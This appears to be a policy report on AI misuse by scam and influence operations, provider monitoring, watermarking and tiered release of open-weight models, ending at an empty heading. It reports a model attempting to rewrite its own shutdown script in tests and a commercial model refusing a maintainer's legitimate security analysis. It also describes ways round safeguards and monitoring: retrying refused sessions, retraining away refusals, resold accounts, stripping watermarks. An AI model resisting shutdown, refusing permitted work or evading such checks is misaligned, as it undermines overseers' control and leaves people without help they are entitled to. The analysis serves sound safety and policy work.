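The February report describes a romance scam. A network probably based in Cambodia bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men who liked golf and yachts. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. Workers there used ChatGPT to write and translate messages urging them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers then invented a final large fee, collected it and blocked the victim. They also had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim an estimated "kill" value. A few workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

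OpenAI published *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) in July. In October, its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

| Operation | What its members used ChatGPT for | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Romance scam in Indonesia | Ads, chat messages, translation, accounts | Hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, judging by the scammers' own messages |
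| Fake law firms offering to recover money for fraud victims | Translation, forged lawyers' credentials | Individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars |
| Cambodian network running romance, investment, gambling and police impersonation scams | Fake personas, translation, forged documents | Possibly hundreds of targets |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Internal reports, fake leaked documents | Some false claims prompted official denials |
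| Seven fake journalists run from Iran | Polishing articles, pitching to editors, writing comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

OpenAI could not verify the scammers' figures, and they may have exaggerated to impress their bosses.

It's hard to measure how quickly OpenAI acted, because an operation may have started long before its members used ChatGPT. Some operations were certainly old when the company exposed them. The first Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the October report. The FBI warned the public about the fake law firms in August 2025, half a year before OpenAI described them.

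OpenAI found some of these operations with help from other companies. The July investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and Meta supplied the lead for another case, a Russian campaign in Africa. A messaging company can notice one account writing to hundreds of strangers, while OpenAI may see only a request for a friendly message in good English.

The Russian campaign in Latin America reached furthest. OpenAI rated it five on a six-point scale, higher than any campaign it had disrupted before, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports. But ChatGPT did little of the persuading. The operators mainly used it to write reports to a superior, and much of the front organisation's published research came from local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI's logs were valuable as intelligence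 because the operators had described their own work in them. The ban itself deprived the campaign of help with paperwork and some forgeries.

A ban in August had even less effect on the rest of the operation it targeted. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. According to Cyber Security News, the operators had registered the institute's website in February 2025 and had not used OpenAI's models to produce its contents. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from other people's work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

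In another case, ChatGPT's refusal probably pushed a user to do the work elsewhere. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned that the police ran copies of DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back to ChatGPT for editing.

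### Open models and resold accounts

Hackers have a similar choice. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reports a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The attackers take software made for security testers, which lets an AI agent search a target for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They run it on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. (An API is a programming interface.)

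Resellers exploit a gap in the monitoring of hosted models. They sell access to accounts that they opened under false names or, probably in some cases, stole, so the provider sees one customer where there may be dozens. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes attackers who, within 36 hours, exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to various models. They targeted databases of keys, the passwords that let software use a hosted model. A provider that cancels a stolen key also cuts off the business it was stolen from.

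With an open model, the attacker needs no account. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the safeguards of older open models such as DeepSeek's are easy to overcome. He said an attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session and try again. On a hosted service, a string of refusals could at least alert the provider.

The NCSC's wording does not show what share of attackers use each route. If most buy resold access, providers could reduce these attacks by policing their customers better, but stricter policing would make little difference if most use open models.

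### What anyone can watch after release

Once the weights are public, model hubs are the easiest place to intervene. A hub can respond to complaints by deleting models whose makers advertise them for crime, though saved copies survive. It can also block re-uploads that have the same file fingerprint, but any change to the file changes the fingerprint. Takedowns can also harm honest users, since models that don't refuse requests are useful to safety researchers and crime novelists.

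Cloud companies have some control over the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. A cloud company knows who pays the bill and can end the contract after a complaint. To detect misuse itself, it would have to inspect what customers do on the machines they rent, and a hospital that keeps patient records there has good reason to object. App stores can remove an app that uses an open image model to undress people in photographs. Neither cloud companies nor app stores can stop someone from running a small model on their own laptop.

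#### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. In one method for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the program that picks the next word slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. A 200-word text without a watermark should contain about 100 of them, and the chance of it containing 130 or more by luck is less than one in 50,000.

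Short messages are much harder to judge. Thirteen favoured words out of 20 is the same proportion, but luck alone produces at least that many about one time in eight. A scammer's text message may therefore be too short to identify. Rewording or translating a longer message also weakens the pattern.

A person with a local copy can leave out the watermark, as they can other labels on AI output. Developers can try to train the watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning or editing the weights can remove it. Even a watermark that nobody could remove would show only that a model wrote the message, and models also write a great deal of honest email.

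A developer can put a fingerprint in a model's weights by training it to give an odd answer to a secret question. If a company's chatbot gives that answer, it probably runs on the developer's model or a derivative of it, even if the company uses another name. The developer can also compare its weights with another model's directly, since fine-tuning usually changes them only a little. These methods can expose a business that breaks a licence, but not a fraudster with a private copy, because the developer can't question that copy or inspect its files.

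#### Incident reports

Developers of open models could learn about misuse from victims, companies and police if they all reported to a shared database. But these groups often don't know whether AI was involved. Sophos, a security company, could show that attackers had used AI in one case because they had left their software on a device Sophos could examine. In many incidents, it says, AI leaves no visible trace in the data that defenders collect. A useful database would therefore record how investigators identified the model and separate proven cases of AI use from suspected ones.

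#### Banks, phone networks and platforms

The most dependable defences work without anyone identifying the model. Suppose the pensioner believes the message from her "grandson" and tries to send him money. Her bank can hold a first payment to a new account for a few hours, check that the account holder's name matches the one she typed, and ask whether someone has told her to hurry. The delay gives her time to ring her real grandson. A phone company can block calls that display a false number and limit how many texts a new SIM card can send. Social media platforms can remove fake accounts and check who is paying for ads.

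OpenAI's evidence suggests that this is a good place to intervene. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and different X accounts published six of them. One post got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827. Six posts are little evidence, but the difference is so large that the audience probably mattered far more than the wording. The campaign against Takaichi reported losing almost 200 social media accounts to takedowns within days, and OpenAI found hardly anyone looking at what remained.

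In the October cases, campaigns that planted stories in established media seem to have reached more people than those that used fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Platforms can do little about planted stories, but editors can check that an unfamiliar contributor exists. A search of Norwegian academic records was enough to cast serious doubt on "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name appeared on 53 articles, many of them in the African press.

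Ordinary security also works against hackers who use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses the NCSC saw attackers exploit was new, and that good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The attacking agents also produce a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so defenders can spot them, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

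These defences also have drawbacks. Holding payments to stop scams can delay an honest tenant's deposit. A platform that checks messages for fraud has to read everybody's. If the messages are encrypted, it has to rely on users' complaints and on patterns, such as how many strangers an account contacts. But honest people face these drawbacks whether criminals use open models, hosted models or no AI, so they are no reason to prefer one kind of release over another.

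### Protection from criminals and exposure to the provider

The main reason for monitoring is to protect people like the pensioner, who never chose to deal with the model. The provider may be able to see the gang at work, and may also see other victims. In its July investigation, OpenAI found records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations that mentioned detention and escape attempts, which suggest forced labour. If the gang had run a model on its own machines, no provider would have seen this evidence.

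Central control can also protect a model's users. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testing found that an update flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues made the comparison.

The case against monitoring is that honest users must rely on a provider that decides what counts as misuse and may have an interest in the outcome. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on Chinese accounts linked to a network that had probably also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI may well have been right to ban the accounts, but it was judging accusations against itself, using evidence that only it could see.

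Logs are also much more dangerous for some people than for others. The Chinese police operation that OpenAI described in February was trying to silence dissidents around the world. A dissident who drafts an article with a hosted model leaves a record that a government may demand or steal. If she runs an open model on her own laptop, the provider has no record to hand over.

On balance, monitoring is worth having on hosted models if the provider concentrates on groups of accounts acting together and doesn't routinely read individual conversations. Scam networks have to write to many strangers, often from many accounts, which makes them stand out from people asking about their health. Staff should open a conversation only after a specific alert, and someone outside the team that issued a ban should hear the appeal. Providers should also publish how many bans they reverse. Deleting logs quickly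 would help privacy but make slow investigations harder, and several of the operations above lasted for months. People who can't accept this tradeoff need the option of running a model themselves. Criminals can do the same, and the evidence so far doesn't show how many do.

### How to tell whether bans reduce harm

We can't answer this question by counting bans. If the number falls, criminals may have given up or gone elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* similarly says that Anthropic's figures cover only its own models and probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

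A provider also can no longer see what a gang is doing once it bans the gang's accounts, so researchers would need messaging companies and banks to track the gang's chat channels, ads and payment accounts for a couple of months afterwards. Those companies and banks should also track similar gangs that the provider has not yet banned because it is still investigating them.

Suppose the banned gangs contacted 10,000 people a week before the ban and 6,000 a week after it, while the other gangs went from 10,000 to 9,000 over the same period. Contacts were falling by about 1,000 anyway, so the ban prevented roughly 3,000 a week. If the banned gangs were back at 9,000 by the third week, the effect lasted only two weeks. A lasting drop in contacts, with a matching drop in the money victims lost, would be good evidence that the ban reduced harm. Investigators may ban the most active gangs first,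 which would skew the comparison, but it would still be far better evidence than a list of closed accounts.

Researchers could also track the price of resold access. If bans make accounts scarce, the price should rise. If it stays the same after a large wave of bans, either the sellers are replacing accounts easily or their customers have moved to something else. Computers that police seize would help show which explanation is right.

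## Releasing models in tiers according to risk

Under tiered release, a developer tests how dangerous a model could be and then decides how openly to share it. Two leading Chinese developers took steps toward this in 2026. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing, and in December DeepSeek published rules for when it would withhold a model's weights. These schemes are meant to prevent very large-scale harm, so they would do little about ordinary fraud or poisoned copies. They also rely on each developer to rate the risk of its own models.

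### From internal use to full release

A developer has several options between keeping a model secret and letting everyone download it.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Anything, including deleting the model |
| Vetted access | Chosen outsiders, through the developer's servers | Watch use, change the filters, end access |
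| Hosted access | Anyone with an account | The same, with far more people to watch |
| Approved download | Chosen outsiders, on their own machines | Enforce a contract |
| Full release | Anyone | Publish a better version and hope people switch |

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the public release of the weights. A developer can move a model down the table at any time but can't bring it back from the last row, where the weights are public. This is the main reason for staged release, in which a developer starts near the top of the table and opens access step by step. In gated release, the developer stops partway and gives access only to people it has approved.

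The Centre for Future Generations recommends letting only approved researchers download models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. It takes the idea from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which share sensitive data only with vetted researchers. Downloading a model would let researchers retrain it and study its internal workings, which they can't do through a chat window.

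However, a single careless or dishonest recipient could leak the model file and make it available to everyone. Suppose a developer approves 500 laboratories, and each independently has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking the file in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks it that year is about 63%. Approving fewer laboratories lowers the risk but excludes more of the people the scheme was meant to help.

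The think tank also suggests sandboxes, where researchers experiment with a model without receiving its weights. This makes the weights much harder to leak, but whoever runs the sandbox decides which experiments to allow. Either arrangement needs staff and computers for as long as it lasts.

### Four factors and three zones

Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework sets out how a developer could choose among these options. They wrote it for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. The framework applies only to models whose dangerous abilities come close to the frontier.

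One of the four factors the developer weighs is the deployment environment, meaning where and how people run the model. For example, a model that is good at breaking into hospital computers would run with filters and logs on Z.ai's servers, while a downloaded copy may run on a hospital's own network or a criminal's private machine.

The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups that can match a model developer's money and expertise. An open release reaches all of them at once, and the more skilled can share altered copies of the model with the rest.

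Enabling capability is what the model can do without safeguards. The framework emphasizes bottlenecks, the abilities without which the crime couldn't happen. If a gang can already find flaws in hospital software but can't write code to exploit them, a model that writes such code helps the gang more than one that finds more flaws.

Societal resilience is how well people can withstand and recover from the harm. Hospitals that fix their software quickly and keep backups can tolerate the public release of a more capable model, and so can a country whose DNA manufacturers check what customers order.

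A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together outpace the fourth. Tse and colleagues give no formula and recommend one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. They accept that people will reach different conclusions about the same model.

The fourth factor is particularly hard to apply to open weights. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it, but an open release reaches every society at once. A developer that assumes hospitals are well defended would underestimate the danger to a poorly funded one abroad. It would be safer to judge a release by the least prepared places where it could do serious harm, although this would make the threshold much stricter.

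#### Testing the worst version someone could make

Since anyone can alter a published model, the framework requires developers to test altered versions as well as the one they intend to publish. They should retrain the model on harmful material or edit its weights, then measure what the altered version can do. Ordinary question-and-answer tests show only the minimum that a determined person could get out of the model.

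A safety test's result depends on how strong an attacker the developer assumes. A model that looks safe after one person has spent a weekend attacking it might look unsafe after a funded team has spent six months. Zhang finds that developers often don't state this assumption, and wants them to specify, before testing, the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

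Developers should also compare the altered model with tools people already have, and repeat the affected tests after any important change to the model. Tests of an earlier version can miss large gains in capability, even when the base model stays the same. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai improved it only through later training. Yet its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German article that draws on Z.ai's own figures.

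#### Green, yellow and red

The developer then assigns the model to a zone. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable for the original and the altered versions that people are likely to make, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, so the developer restricts access or opens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has assessed the model again. If a model turns out, after release, to belong in the red zone, only outside defences remain, such as hubs deleting copies and companies repairing their software.

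The yellow zone matters most because it covers the models on which reasonable people disagree. The framework is also vaguest there about when a developer may move from restricted access to full release. A delay alone can improve only one of the four factors, resilience, by giving defenders time to prepare. It doesn't make the model less capable or its future users more honest. The developer can also use the time to change the model, but that helps only if the change lasts after the weights are public, and trained refusals generally don't.

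### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's own example of a staged release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 that it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay.

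Outside specialists had access to the model before the public could download it. They came from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and from security teams including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name.) With the model's help, they found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including more than 1,000 of medium or high severity. Z.ai's paying subscribers could use the hosted model by 15 August, and Z.ai released the weights on 28 August.

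The search for flaws is the part of the staged release most likely to have helped. Criminals can't use a repaired flaw, even with a model that has no safeguards. The number of the 2,436 flaws that software makers had repaired by 28 August would therefore be a good measure of what the release achieved.

The new safeguards probably achieved less. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the download, and people with the weights can undo it. KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai accomplished in the two weeks.

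People also disagreed about how much danger remained. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but it also knows a lot about what such models can do.

KIberblick expresses less concern, because the most heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, and somebody who can afford a machine for that could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. The cost comparison is fair, but a hosted provider can close a user's account. The article also describes why defenders dislike depending on such a provider. A volunteer who maintained an open-source program asked a commercial model to analyse a flaw in it, and the model refused.

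The GLM-5.3 licence also requires companies with over $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass Z.ai's security review before they sell access to the model. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud businesses, but none over a criminal gang that runs the model on its own servers.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026. The company reaffirmed that it would keep publishing weights, but set conditions for its most capable models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it will now decide separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to publish its weights.

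The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek rates a model in each area separately. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore still get the strictest rating if it is unusually good at, say, hacking.

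| Level in a risk area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open model | Its standard assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, risk-reduction measures, tests without service-level safeguards, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a margin of safety, recorded internally, and the committee's approval |

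DeepSeek takes its red lines, the outcomes it treats as unacceptable, from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At L2, it must also consider releasing the model in stages and favor measures that still work after release, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Zhidx. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report from the Chinese news portal Phoenix.

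Before DeepSeek publishes any model, it will test it without the filters that surround its hosted service. These filters can make a large difference, as shown by Concordia AI's evaluation of V4-Pro-0813, which DeepSeek commissioned and which was released on 25 November. In one test, ChinaTechNews reports, the model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. People who download the model run it without those safeguards, so the lower figure alone would have been badly misleading about the model they use.

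But these tests, as reported, are easier to pass than the ones Tse and colleagues want, because they turn off the filters but leave the model's trained refusals in place. A model might pass because it refuses to help with an attack, even though somebody with the weights could soon make it comply. Testers would also need to remove the refusals before measuring what the model can do.

The L3 rule also requires evidence that may be hard to get. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. If DeepSeek took a similar view of an L3 model, it couldn't honestly record a margin of safety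 and would have to keep the weights private.

#### What happened to the document

By 4 December, a day after DeepSeek published the policy, it had disappeared from the company's website. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), compared the page on both days and described the policy from copies that social media users had saved. It gave no reason for the removal. On 5 December, ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current and didn't mention that it had been removed.

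DeepSeek may have been correcting a mistake or reconsidering the policy. Until it restores the document or explains itself, the levels are better evidence of what the company was considering than of what it will do.

#### Making the model less dangerous instead

A developer can also change the model so that it qualifies for a more open form of release. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open weights. Moonshot had already announced such measures for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Under DeepSeek's scheme, these changes could move a model from L3 to L2 or even L1 for cyberattacks.

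That rating would be right only if outsiders couldn't easily restore the ability. GLM-5.3 is a reason for caution, because Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score for exploiting flaws without training a new base model. Z.ai had a leading developer's staff and computers, so few criminals could do the same, but a government could.

### When the reference moves

DeepSeek's levels depend on which models other companies have released, so a model's level can change even if the model itself doesn't. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a scale of hacking ability and the frontier is at 80.

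| Situation | Best open model | Frontier | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek wants to publish a strong model | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| It has published that model and has another ready | 70 | 80 | 69 | L1 |
| A rival has published a model that scores 78 | 78 | 80 | 77 | L1 |
| The frontier has risen | 78 | 90 | 82 | L2 |

The model that scores 70 needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Once DeepSeek has published that model, it becomes the reference, and a later model that scores 69 is only L1. This makes sense if the aim is to assess marginal risk, because a criminal who can download the first model gains little from a slightly weaker one.

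The third row is more troubling because the rival might not have checked its model against any red lines. DeepSeek could still publish a model that scores 77 after only a standard assessment, even though nobody had examined whether a model that strong was safe to release. The least careful developer would in effect set the standard for everyone who used the scheme.

The model in the last row scores 82. It would have been L3 when the frontier was at 80 but is L2 now, even though it is just as useful to a hacker as before. DeepSeek would still have to do a red-line analysis, but the L3 rule would no longer require it to find a margin of safety.

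Red lines don't move in this way, because they describe outcomes rather than a position in a ranking. But L1 models don't go through the analysis, which is a weakness. DeepSeek could fix this by checking the strongest L1 models against the red lines every few months, regardless of what competitors had released.

Small increases in risk can add up, so Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether a series of releases has changed where the threshold should be. According to 程, DeepSeek also plans to record how much each model adds to the cumulative risk. The record will be useful only if the company is prepared to withhold a model because of it.

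### A government test days before release

Outside evaluators can test a model before its weights are public, as they did with Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, released their joint results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

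The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable models did so in six and seven of theirs. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker.

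K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

On these results, K3 would be at L2 for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's rules, since it was stronger than the best open model but clearly below the frontier. Its release would have needed approval from DeepSeek's committee. Moonshot had no such rule. The assessment records no change to Moonshot's plans, and neither institute could have ordered one.

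The test did give defenders and politicians a good estimate of the danger a few days before the weights appeared. This was useful because American officials were arguing about a ban that month and had little besides leaderboard scores to go on. But the estimate was rough, because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and its overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. The results also don't cover a version retrained for hacking, though Tse and colleagues consider testing one necessary before an open release.

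### Would tiers stop fraud or poisoned copies?

According to 观察者网, DeepSeek uses "harmful manipulation" to mean persuasion or deception that could sway large populations or highly influential decision-makers. The framework by Tse and colleagues likewise sets its red line at large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. Neither would cover a scam that takes one family's savings, such as a message to a pensioner from someone posing as her grandson.

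If a syndicate used a model to run tens of thousands of romance scams at once, it would be deceiving people on a large scale, and a developer could reasonably count that when rating the model's risk. But a model would rarely get a high rating for this reason, because almost any new model adds little to what existing open models can already do for written fraud.

A tiered scheme could restrict models that help with fraud only if its threshold were so low that it also restricted most useful language models. Tiers are the wrong tool for this, and it is better to rely on banks, phone companies and social media platforms to stop fraud.

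Fake intimate images are harder to set aside, because open models have clearly made them easier to produce. They don't fit any of DeepSeek's four areas. A developer of image models should add an area for them, because here the choice between hosting a model and publishing it makes a real difference to the victims.

Tiers also don't solve the bookkeeper's problem, because a developer rates a model before publishing it, and she downloaded a copy that a stranger had altered afterwards. She is most likely to use a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, and such models usually fall into the lowest tier, where developers take the fewest precautions. A low rating also doesn't mean that a model resists hijacking, since a model rated L1 in all four areas could still obey an instruction hidden in an email.

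Restricting the strongest models might slightly increase this danger. People who can't get an official download may look for a leaked copy, and they would have no published fingerprint to check it against. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

Developers could reduce the risk of poisoned copies by signing their files and publishing their own compressed versions with every release, whatever its tier. This would protect more people like the bookkeeper than adding another tier for models they could never run.

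### Who checks a developer's own rating?

Developers mostly make the decisions about tiered release themselves. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, all from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it thinks that necessary. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article in the business newspaper Yicai, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will strictly keep their safety promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

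DeepSeek proposes some protection against this. The people who test a model must be organisationally independent of those who release it, and each model card (the document that accompanies a release) must list the risks assessed and explain the decision to publish. But DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, so readers could learn that the company had found a margin but be unable to judge whether it was wide enough.

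The rating also leaves a lot of room for judgement, because DeepSeek relies on experts and sets no fixed numerical limits. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly ahead of the hosted models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was behind both on exploiting the flaws. A developer would rate GLM-5.3 as L3 if they gave more weight to finding flaws, or L2 if they gave more weight to exploiting them.

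Small differences in scores can matter just as much. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's 2025 tests on practical biology questions, its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. A gap that small could separate L2 from L3, and changing a few questions could erase it. A company eager to release a model will be tempted to choose questions that keep its score just below the frontier.

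Outside evaluation helps, but the evaluator's independence matters. DeepSeek deserves credit for commissioning Concordia AI and for the publication of an unflattering result. But Concordia AI also co-wrote the red lines that DeepSeek uses, and it wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, whose release is the framework's example. Concordia AI may evaluate models honestly and well, but a second evaluator with no part in writing the rules would be more convincing.

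The Centre for Future Generations argues that without common standards and more transparency, nobody can verify whether a company follows its own safety framework or whether the framework works. One of its examples is Meta, which in 2025 published the weights of its most advanced models at the time without a public assessment of them against its own rules.

Government institutes are the most obvious candidates for the job, and the Kimi K3 test shows that they can produce useful results within a week. To check a rating properly, they would need the weights before release, several weeks, and permission to retrain the model as an attacker would. They should also choose the tests, after the developer has finished the model. A developer could offer all this voluntarily, or a law could require it, as the tiers proposed for Chinese law might. Companies would have good reasons to hesitate, since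 they could be giving their most valuable file to a foreign government.

Outsiders can check a model more thoroughly once its weights are public. Anyone with enough computing power can remove its refusals, repeat the developer's tests and show that a model rated L1 should have been L3. By then nobody can withdraw the model, so the discovery can only affect how much people trust the developer's next rating.

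## Legal limits on publishing and using weights

As of early December 2026, neither the European Union, the United States nor China generally bans publishing a model's weights. The EU requires developers of the most capable models, open or closed, to test them and reduce their risks. Several American bills would let the government block a dangerous release, and Chinese legal scholars have proposed keeping some models unpublished, but none of these proposals is law yet. These measures are meant to prevent large-scale harm and would have done little for the pensioner with the false grandson or the bookkeeper with the poisoned download, who depend more on laws against fraud and hacking.

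### What a law can restrict

A government can try to control a model's publication, its import or use, the hosting and computing it needs, or the harm someone does with it.

| What the law restricts | Whom it can reach | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers with staff or customers in the country | Developers abroad, and anyone who already has a copy |
| Importing or using a model | Businesses and public bodies, which inspectors can visit | People running a private copy |
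| Hosting and computing | Model hubs, cloud companies, chip sellers | People running small models on ordinary computers |
| The harmful act | Anyone the police can identify and arrest | Criminals abroad or never identified |

A law that restricts publishing weights has to be applied before any harm occurs, because ordering a developer to stop publishing does little once people have copied the file. A law against a harmful act, such as fraud, is usually enforced afterwards, when the victim's money may already be in another country. But it doesn't restrict anyone else's models, and it treats a gang that uses ChatGPT the same as one that runs Llama.

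### What the EU spares open models

The EU's AI Act is in force and applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever they are based. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

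Developers of open-source models don't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for businesses, or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary because, according to the Act's preamble, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data behind it.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The developer can keep the training data secret, so this test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's definition. But under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or restricts users above a certain size. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 might not qualify, because it makes very large companies pass a security review before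 they sell access.

The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that they are among the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. By that rule, a model with 100 billion weights, all used for every token, reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

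Above the threshold, developers of open and closed models have the same extra duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though the last duty makes little sense for a model that anyone may download. Ending the exemption here is reasonable. Outsiders can inspect an open model, which can replace some paperwork, but developers still need to find out whether the model is dangerous before they release it. According to the preamble, compliance may also be harder after an open release.

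Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would end access to a hosted model in Europe, but copies of an open model would remain even if its official page were taken down.

#### Who falls below the line

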